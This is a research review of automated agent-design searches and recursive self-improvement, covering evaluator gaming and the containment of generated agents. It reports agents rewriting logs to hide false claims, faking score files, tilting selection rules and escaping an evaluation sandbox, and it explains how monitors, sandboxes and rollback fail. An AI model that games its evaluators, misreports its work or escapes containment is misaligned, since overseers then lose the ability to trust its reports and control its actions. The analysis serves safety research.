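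Another check catches invented evidence. Before an edit, a model diagnoses what went wrong in the parent's runs and must support the diagnosis with a quotation from the logs. A program then searches the cited file for those exact words. If they aren't there, the model gets one more try, and if that also fails, the search ignores the diagnosis. This keeps a made-up quotation from influencing the next edit, but the diagnosis can still be wrong when the quotation is real.

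MaMa is more exposed to gaming because model judges assign both of its scores. Nöther and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 50 sampled runs and found good agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.88 for safety and 0.80 for quality. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But a search tends to find designs that a judge gets wrong, so agreement on a random sample is only limited reassurance.

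In the evolved designs, if a compromised agent sent spam, other agents would notice and send an apology, though the spam had already gone out. If the judge gave the run a higher safety rating because of the apology, the search would reward cleaning up after harm as well as preventing it. The paper doesn't report how the judge rated such runs. The targeted attacks provide some protection against this problem, because a fixed rule scores them by checking only whether the harmful action happened.

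Wang and colleagues report no gamed safety score, and their separate controller would stop a candidate from editing its results.

### Resistance to attack and resistance to gaming

These searches mostly measured how well an agent resists an attacker or avoids writing vulnerable code, which leaves out many other ways an agent can be unsafe. For example, an agent that resists every injected instruction may still delete a database because it misunderstood the user.

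Agent-SafetyBench comes closer to this broader kind of safety. Its 2,000 cases cover eight categories of risk, and many involve ordinary failures such as acting without enough information or ignoring a known constraint. Wang and colleagues made the least progress on this benchmark, with 62% of responses still unsafe after the search. The weaker model may be part of the reason. Prompt injection may also be easier to prevent, because a harness can often block it by controlling which instructions the agent obeys. A poor decision about a legitimate request may be harder to catch because it can look like normal work.

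None of the four studies included evaluator gaming in its measure of safety. An agent with node 114's edit to its log could still resist injected instructions and write secure code, so it could score well on all of these safety tests while producing a record that hides its false claims.

A search could measure this directly by scoring each run twice, once from the candidate's own log and once from a separate record of what the model claimed and which tools really ran. If the candidate's own log gave the higher score, the search could count the difference as a safety failure. The comparison would miss gaming that raises both scores, such as a stock phrase that sways a model judge.

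## Containment of generated agents and their code

A search has to run a candidate to score it, even if the score includes safety. Nearly half of the new agents in the DGM's SWE-bench experiment couldn't edit a codebase, and this became clear only after they ran. Containment limits the damage a candidate can do while it runs, whatever its code contains.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Agent searches often use containers as sandboxes for untrusted code. Container software such as Docker gives each program its own file system, which holds only the files that the designers copy or share into it. If a candidate agent deletes every file it can find, it destroys the container's contents, and the search can start the next candidate in a fresh container. But if the designers share a folder of results with the container, the candidate can delete that too.

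Containers on one machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which makes escape harder but uses more memory.

A candidate with a private file system can still upload passwords or attack another computer unless designers also limit its network access. They usually can't block all traffic, because most agents call a language model over the internet, but they can restrict the container to that one service or have a separate program pass on the calls.

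Each additional site that an agent is allowed to reach adds some risk. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a search in which the same model solves tasks and then edits the harness that runs it. While editing, the model can reach only a few sites, such as package registries, where programmers download code libraries. This is a reasonable exception for a programming agent, but anyone can publish on many of these registries, so the agent could install something harmful. It could also find answers there. If a task asks for a bug fix in an old version of a library, a later release may already contain the fix.

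### Limits on time, resources and edits

A time limit stops a candidate that hangs. In one of Xu's runs, a test script the model had written never finished, and the session ran out of time. In the repair session that followed, the model changed its own harness to limit how long commands could run.

Time limits do little against damage that happens quickly. If every running copy of a program starts one more copy each second, there will be over a million copies after 20 seconds, well within the 300 seconds SICA allows per problem. The AI Scientist produced this kind of runaway growth, and preventing it requires a cap on memory or on the number of processes. Caps on storage and spending prevent full disks and large bills.

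SICA's limits were fairly loose. Robeyns and colleagues capped the cost at $10 per problem, but the average was around $2. The 300-second limit evidently didn't apply when SICA edited its own code, since a round of editing could take about an hour.

Designers can also restrict which files a candidate may change. This protects the scoring code and the records of other candidates, but it doesn't control what the permitted code does when it runs. In ADAS, the meta agent writes only one function, inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines. But Hu and colleagues let it use ordinary Python, so the function could delete files or start other programs unless a sandbox prevented it.

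### Logs, human review and rollback

Logs help people find out what went wrong only if somebody reads them. The DGM produced 80 agents in about two weeks, roughly one every four hours, so a person could have read each change as it appeared. Faster searches would make this much harder. Zhang and colleagues warn in their paper on Hyperagents that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them.

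They also report human oversight throughout their experiments, but the search doesn't seem to wait for a person to approve each change. According to a Mintlify documentation page for the system, it applies each generated edit directly to the repository and then runs the code. Human oversight here probably means that someone can notice a problem and stop the run, which is useful but may come too late to prevent the first harm.

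Rollback returns a search to an earlier version of the agent. It can undo a bad edit, but it can't recall a sent email or make leaked data secret again. It also depends on a person or program detecting the bad edit.

Xu's search keeps the previous harness if a new one fails to run, but it doesn't compare their scores. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, added code that deleted old parts of long conversations, so the agent lost information it needed. The model made the loss worse over the next three updates, each of which reduced the history kept, from 480,000 characters at first to 48,000 by the end. The search accepted every version because each one ran. The final harness scored 9.2 points lower than the initial one.

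### What published searches report

The table compares the controls reported for five searches. "Not reported" means that the description of the search doesn't mention the control, though the researchers may still have used it.

| Control | ADAS | SICA | DGM | Hyperagents | Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Not reported | Not reported | Sandbox | Docker containers with a restricted workspace | Isolated sandboxes |
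| Network | Not reported | Not reported | Limited access | No general external access | A few sites while editing |
| Time and resources | Not reported | 300 seconds and $10 per problem | Strict time and resource limits | Time, memory and compute limits | Time limits on tasks and editing sessions |
| Editable code | One function | Whole codebase, including the monitor | Agent's own codebase | Agent's own code, including how it improves itself | Whole harness, but not the interface that runs it |
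| Logs | Archive of agents and scores | Archive and a live view of events | Full history of code changes | Prompts, tool calls, code changes and results | Full run records |
| Human review | Not reported | Web interface for watching runs | Monitoring of scores and code changes | Oversight throughout | Recommended before use |
| Rollback | Archive keeps earlier designs | Next edit starts from the best agent so far | Archive allows it | Archive keeps earlier agents | Old harness stays if the new one fails its checks |

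Hyperagents has the clearest limits, but "no general external network access" doesn't specify which connections remained. The DGM paper is vaguer. Its main text confines self-modification to the agent's own Python codebase, but its ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses". Zhang and colleagues probably didn't mean that agents could edit the rules that scored them, but the wording should be more precise because this distinction matters a lot for gaming.

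SICA relies mostly on people and a second model to watch the agent. Robeyns and colleagues consider this a strong safeguard because the agent's underlying model doesn't change, and say it would be clearly inadequate on its own if the system also retrained that model. The second model's default instructions deal mainly with agents that are stuck, off task or wasting resources, so it might not flag an agent that makes steady progress while doing something dangerous.

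The DGM repository's setup instructions require Docker, and Zhang and colleagues warn users there that generated code "may still behave destructively". Users have to accept that risk. The Hyperagents readme, as quoted on Mintlify, has nearly the same warning. The ADAS readme, as reproduced on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, also has a warning that the system runs untrusted code written by a model. The ADAS developers were therefore aware of the danger, even though their description of the search algorithm doesn't mention a sandbox.

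### Safeguards outside the editable harness

If an agent can edit its own harness, it can remove any safety restriction written there. Xu's answer is to put every safeguard in a part of the system that the agent can't modify. This would have ruled out earlier designs such as SICA, whose agents could edit their monitor, and STOP, whose sandbox depended on a setting in the code that the model was rewriting.

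Xu lists five safeguards:

- A fixed execution interface gives the harness only two functions, one for calling the model and one for running a shell command. It also records the whole run. An agent can redesign its own log, as node 114 did, but the interface's record stays intact.
- An acceptance check rejects any update that changes files outside the harness. It also rejects updates that add too many lines or fail a trial run with a stand-in for the model. The check protects the other safeguards from editing, but it doesn't examine whether the new code is safe.
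- Isolated sandboxes keep destructive commands away from the rest of the system.
- Network limits apply while the model edits its harness, so it has to rely on its own knowledge and the records of earlier runs.
- A program scans the evaluation runs for signs of cheating, and other agents examine each run it flags. A confirmed case scores zero. Xu reports no confirmed cases.

With these safeguards in a small fixed layer, the agent still has a lot of freedom to modify itself usefully. The interface can't display images, for example, but some of the models wrote their own image viewers using its two functions. With GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the evolved harnesses scored about 5 points higher than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

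An instruction is harder to protect in this way than a technical limit. The starting harness tells the model never to cheat, but the model can delete that line. Xu also ends every task description, which comes from outside the harness, with a rule against copying published answers. But the harness still assembles the model's input, so a bad edit could cut off the end of a long description, including the rule.

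In a similar accident, GPT-5.6 Sol added code to shorten long conversations, and in banking tasks this code deleted customers' requests. Blocking a network connection is more robust than giving an instruction because the block works even if the model hasn't seen the instruction.

The experiment doesn't show how much each safeguard helped, since Xu didn't test the design choices separately. The absence of confirmed cheating is encouraging, but it could mean that the models followed the rule, that the safeguards worked, or that the scan missed something. Xu's search also accepts any harness that runs, whatever its score, so a gamed score doesn't give a candidate the advantage it would in the DGM. A gamed score can still distort the model's choice of what to change next.

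### Gaming inside an intact sandbox

A stricter sandbox would not have stopped node 114, which edited only code it was allowed to change. Containment can't prevent this kind of gaming because the search needs some information to leave the sandbox. Suppose a candidate attempts 50 tasks in a container and writes the number it solved to a file, and a program outside reads the file and records the score. If the candidate solves 20 tasks but its harness writes "50", the program records a perfect score, even though only the permitted file has left the container.

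Running the scoring code outside the container would stop this trick. A candidate could still exploit a weakness in the tests themselves, for example by submitting a lookup table of the expected outputs, because sandboxing doesn't detect answers that score well without being good.

A sandbox can also make an unsafe agent look harmless, because nothing it deletes there matters. A company that later connects the same agent to its real database loses that protection. Zhang and colleagues didn't deploy the agents that the DGM found, and discourage using them without a sandbox.

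Xu recommends reviewing evolved code before use. This should be feasible for the harnesses in that experiment, which were 221 to 1,086 lines long after the first five updates. But review may not be enough, since some unsafe behaviour comes from the model and appears only when the agent runs. A more informative test would be to give the agent access to realistic but fake accounts and data, then check what it does with them.

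### A failure of isolation in July 2026

Isolation can also fail outright. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

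OpenAI was evaluating agents in this incident, not generating new designs and selecting among them, so the incident doesn't show how often candidates in a search would escape. The agents' interest in the scorer is still relevant, because knowing how a scorer works can help an agent game it. If a search relies on its sandbox to keep the scoring method secret, an escape could both expose other computers to attack and make the scores unreliable.

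## What gaming in agent search says about recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an improved AI system carries out the next round of its own improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Agent search is a small version of this loop, which researchers can run in days or weeks and examine afterwards. It is less clear how much they can learn from its failures about larger loops, in which AI systems help train their own successors.

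### The argument that these cases are an early sign

The argument for treating the known cases of gaming as a warning rests on four claims:

- A self-improving system has to decide which changes to keep, and it relies on imperfect measures because nobody can prove that a change is an improvement.
- Later versions inherit changes that scored well for bad reasons.
- A more capable system finds subtler exploits.
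- People review a smaller share of the changes as these become faster and more complex.

Some of the clearest statements of this concern come from the people who build the searches. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modification could amplify misalignment and that an agent's internal logic could become too complex for people to understand or control. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues worry that change could outrun human audits, and say that safeguards such as sandboxing may become infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

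The claims about imperfect measures and inheritance are well supported. Some flawed edits from the first ten iterations of Hyperagents and the DGM were still active at the end of the runs. Bad luck can have a similar effect. AIDE², a search over research agents by the company Weco, always edits the highest-scoring agent so far, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* points out that one falsely accepted rewrite could derail everything that follows. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that SICA's first ideas heavily influenced its later ones, so a poor early suggestion often led to more.

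The evidence on whether more capable systems find subtler exploits is mixed. Thaman found far more exploitation in a DeepSeek model trained further by reinforcement learning than in its sibling. But in SpecBench, weaker models tended to have larger gaps, and AIDE²'s later agents gamed held-out tasks less than its first one did. A falling rate could mean that exploits have become harder to spot, though this is unlikely to explain the AIDE² result, because the test compares a kernel's measured speed with its effect on training and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the exploit.

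One human reviewer could have kept up with the DGM, but not with a search that ran many times faster. Automated auditors can read far more than a person can, but they miss some flaws.

### The argument against a direct inference

The main objection is that agent search differs from full recursive self-improvement in important ways. In the searches described so far, the underlying model never changes, the tasks are narrow, a fixed rule usually determines which designs survive, and the known exploits are in code or text that people can read.

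The narrowness of the tasks is a weak reason for comfort, because a loop that improves AI research in general would include many open-ended tasks. Huang and colleagues found far more gaming on open-ended tasks than on tasks that required a specific working program. But the loop's products would also face more independent checks. For example, a lookup table can pass a compiler benchmark, but it would fail when someone tried to compile a new program.

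Readable code helps, but reading it isn't always enough. AIDE85, the final agent from AIDE²'s main run, has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution because of one lucky score. The rule lowers each solution's score according to how far it is from the top solutions' median. Suppose the scores are 90, 80 and 70 and the penalty is half the distance from the median. The adjusted scores are then 85, 80 and 65, so the solution that scored 90 still wins.

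Weco replayed the rule over recorded runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent selected, but a reviewer reading the code would probably have counted it as a safeguard. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* acknowledges that the evolved agents are hard to interpret, and that it is unclear which components improve performance and which are left over from earlier steps. If agents are already this hard to interpret after seven accepted rewrites, people can't count on understanding one after hundreds.

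### Frozen models and weight updates

The most important difference is probably that the model was frozen, so node 114's trick was in a few lines of code that anyone could read and delete. There is currently no way to do this with a trick that training has spread across a model's weights.

Robeyns and colleagues make the same distinction. They trust observability (people being able to see everything the agent does) as a safeguard for SICA, but not on its own for systems that also update the model's weights. One reason they give is that it would be difficult, though not impossible, for a model with fixed weights to hide messages in its written reasoning.

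Some loops already change both the harness and the weights. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Hexo Labs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the records of another agent's runs and decides whether to edit that agent's harness or train its model, gpt-oss-120b. On all three tasks tested, Claude edited the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training.

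| Task | Starting agent | Best with harness edits only | Best with harness edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the criminal charge in Chinese legal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a GPU kernel (1,500 divided by running time) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Restoring missing gene-activity data (quality score, at most 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

These results suggest that harness-only searches underestimate what a self-improving system could do. On the kernel task, harness edits alone made the program about 1.1 times as fast, while adding training made it 14 times as fast. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the combined version also had more rounds of optimisation and the experiment has no version with training alone. In the legal task, the scripts that earned the training reward ran on the same test cases that produced the reported accuracy of 70.1%.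 Training therefore directly optimised that score, and accuracy on new cases could be lower.

Hebbar and colleagues also identify a new form of Goodhart's law, "coupled co-evolutionary Goodhart". Harness edits and training both optimize for the same fixed evaluator, and each changes the conditions under which the other works. They expect this to produce agents that score well on that evaluator but fail when either the harness or the model changes.

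For example, suppose an evaluator accepts any response that contains the correct answer. A harness edit that asks the model for several possible answers would raise the score. Training would then reward the model for listing answers, and the model might keep doing so after the developers removed the edit. They could return to an older copy of the model, but they would lose everything useful the model had learned since. Hebbar and colleagues present the problem as a limitation of their method and don't measure how often it occurs.

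Agent search uses frozen models, which weakens any direct inference from it about how often larger loops will go wrong. But this doesn't make those loops look safer, because flaws in weights are harder to find and remove.

SIA is still some way from full recursive self-improvement, because the model that decides what to change stays the same even as the agent it trains improves.

### Letting agents edit the selection rule

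Zhang and colleagues kept the rule for choosing parents fixed in their main *Hyperagents* experiments for safety, to prevent gaming, and to keep the runs comparable. They also describe letting the system modify more of itself, eventually including its hardware, as a direction for future work, so later experiments may not keep the rule fixed.

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let each new agent rewrite the code that selects parents. The search began by choosing parents at random, then used the latest working agent's version of the code. They compared this search with one that always chose at random and one that used their own handwritten rule, running each five times on paper review and robot reward design.

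| Selection rule | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handwritten | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. If we take them at face value, the agents recovered about 60% of the advantage that the handwritten rule had over random choice. In every run, they soon arrived at versions of a standard method that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to agents with few children. Later versions were more elaborate, and Zhang and colleagues think this complexity may be why the agents didn't beat the handwritten rule.

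An editable selection rule also creates a new way to game the search. Normally a candidate has to raise its score to gain more descendants, but a candidate that can edit the rule could favour its own lineage whatever its score. This could happen by accident, since some of the evolved rules included a bonus for recent agents. If such a bonus were large enough, the search would always build on the newest agent, an approach that did badly in the DGM experiments. Zhang and colleagues don't report a rule that favoured the agent that wrote it.

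But there is an old precedent in EURISKO, a 1981 program that tried to improve itself. It learned to forge contributions in its own list of discoverers, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject. EURISKO was far less capable than current models, so gaming the credit for improvements doesn't seem to require much intelligence.

Candidates may be able to influence how a rule is applied even if they can't edit it. In AIDE², one task's hidden scoring script had a bug that made it fail on every test case if a single case failed. AIDE85 contains a patch that prevents this. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* presents the patch as a repair, which seems right, and it is encouraging that the agent fixed the bug instead of exploiting it. But agent code that can stop a hidden evaluation from crashing might also be able to affect the result in less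 helpful ways.

### The ignition test

Runaway improvement depends on whether better agents are also better at making improvements. Suppose the first round of a loop makes an agent 10 points better, and each later gain is r times the one before. With r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20 points. With r = 1.2, each gain is larger than the last, at least until the loop reaches some other limit.

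AIDE²'s main run provides little evidence about r, because the improved agents were never used to make further improvements. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next round edited, but AIDE-human, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years, did all the editing.

Weco therefore ran what it calls an ignition test to see whether an improved agent runs the loop better than the agent that produced it. It started two sets of searches from AIDE47, the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run. AIDE47 proposed the rewrites in one set, and AIDE-human proposed them in the other. Each set had three runs of 50 steps.

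The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE47 in charge and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE47's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, so AIDE47 may work faster. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* calls the test inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few.

Settling the question would take a much larger experiment. If the true difference between the agents were one standard deviation of the variation between runs, researchers would need about 17 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting it. For a difference half that size, they would need about 64. Each run would take about four days at the main run's pace. Researchers would also need to confirm a better grade on outside tasks, because both agents were trying to raise that grade.

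The mathematics-grading experiment in *Hyperagents* is stronger evidence that a system can get better at improving. Zhang and colleagues found that transferring only the evolved improvement procedure gave a gain of 0.620, almost the same as transferring the whole agent, while transferring only the part that solves tasks gave 0.100. The starting agent scored zero partly because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format rather than better grading.

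The advantage was much smaller in a longer experiment. After 200 iterations in which the agents could keep changing their improvement procedures, searches starting from evolved agents reached 0.640 and searches starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also report that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the evaluation never changed.

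*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It concludes that existing studies don't yet establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### How much AI research is automated

AI companies now report that their models do a large part of their technical work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

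These are the companies' own measurements, and they describe how much work AI does rather than who directs it. The technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, notes that people still set the goals, evaluations and budgets. The blogger also notes that Anthropic says it has not reached recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI also scores its models on an internal "RSI Index", which covers tasks such as debugging research systems, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. As 虎嗅网 explains, OpenAI hasn't published the full task list or the formula, so the score doesn't mean the model is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement. A model could score well by being a good research assistant without being any better at designing its successor.

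The latest claims go further, but the evidence for them is second-hand. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, reports that OpenAI has rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement. The same post quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which is well short of a loop that runs by itself.

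The best independent evidence comes from an 11-week study by METR, which used confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, says METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It estimated that AI might be responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that the figure was uncertain.

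If the estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate, so AI contributed a lot. But this doesn't show that the loop is self-reinforcing, because a constant multiplier of 1.9 means faster but steady progress. In a self-reinforcing loop, the multiplier would keep rising as the models improved. METR also found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the key stages of training without human involvement.

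AI systems now seem to produce many of the changes that developers choose between, and developers choose partly by benchmark scores. Some of the gaming problems in agent search therefore probably already apply to the development of leading models. 虎嗅网 reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed.

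### What would favour each side

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that current experiments are a credible path to recursive self-improvement. He was commenting on work such as A-Evolve-Training, a system that made modest improvements to a language model over four rounds of training. elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* reports his argument that programs have for decades used feedback to improve themselves. He thinks continual improvement would also require better training, more hardware and demanding real-world tests.

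Bentley questions whether the loop will take off, but gaming could be a problem even if it doesn't. Gaming could also make the loop look more powerful than it is. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* mentions that real gains are hard to verify when a system can exploit weaknesses in its tests or select favourable results.

Larger ignition tests would help to show whether Bentley is right. His view would gain support if improved agents still drove the loop no better than their predecessors, or if progress kept levelling off even when researchers added new tasks. It would lose support if each new agent drove the loop better than the last and the gains held up on tasks not used in the search.

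Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who worked on both the DGM and *Hyperagents*, are among those who warn about larger self-improvement loops. To test whether self-improvement amplifies misalignment, researchers could give every generation a safety test and keep the results out of the search. If safety scores fell steadily while task scores rose, and fell faster than in lineages with the same number of edits but no selection, that would be good evidence of amplification. If safety scores stayed level across several long searches, the concern would be weaker, at least for systems that change only their harness.

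Testing the claim that more capable models game evaluators in subtler ways requires a different experiment. Researchers could run the same search with a weaker and a stronger model, using an evaluator in which they had planted flaws. The warning would look more serious if the stronger model exploited more of the flaws and human reviewers caught a smaller share of its exploits. The results would favour the sceptics if the stronger model usually ignored or repaired the flaws, as AIDE85 did with the broken scoring script.

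Robeyns and colleagues take a position between these two. They find observability fairly reassuring in harness-only systems, but not once training changes the model. Researchers could check this by introducing the same unwanted behavior into some agents through harness edits and into others through training, then asking auditors to find it. If the auditors did equally well with both, results from harness searches would be a better guide to larger loops than Robeyns and colleagues suggest. If they found the behavior in the code but missed it in the weights, a low rate of detected gaming in a system that trains itself would not be very reassuring.
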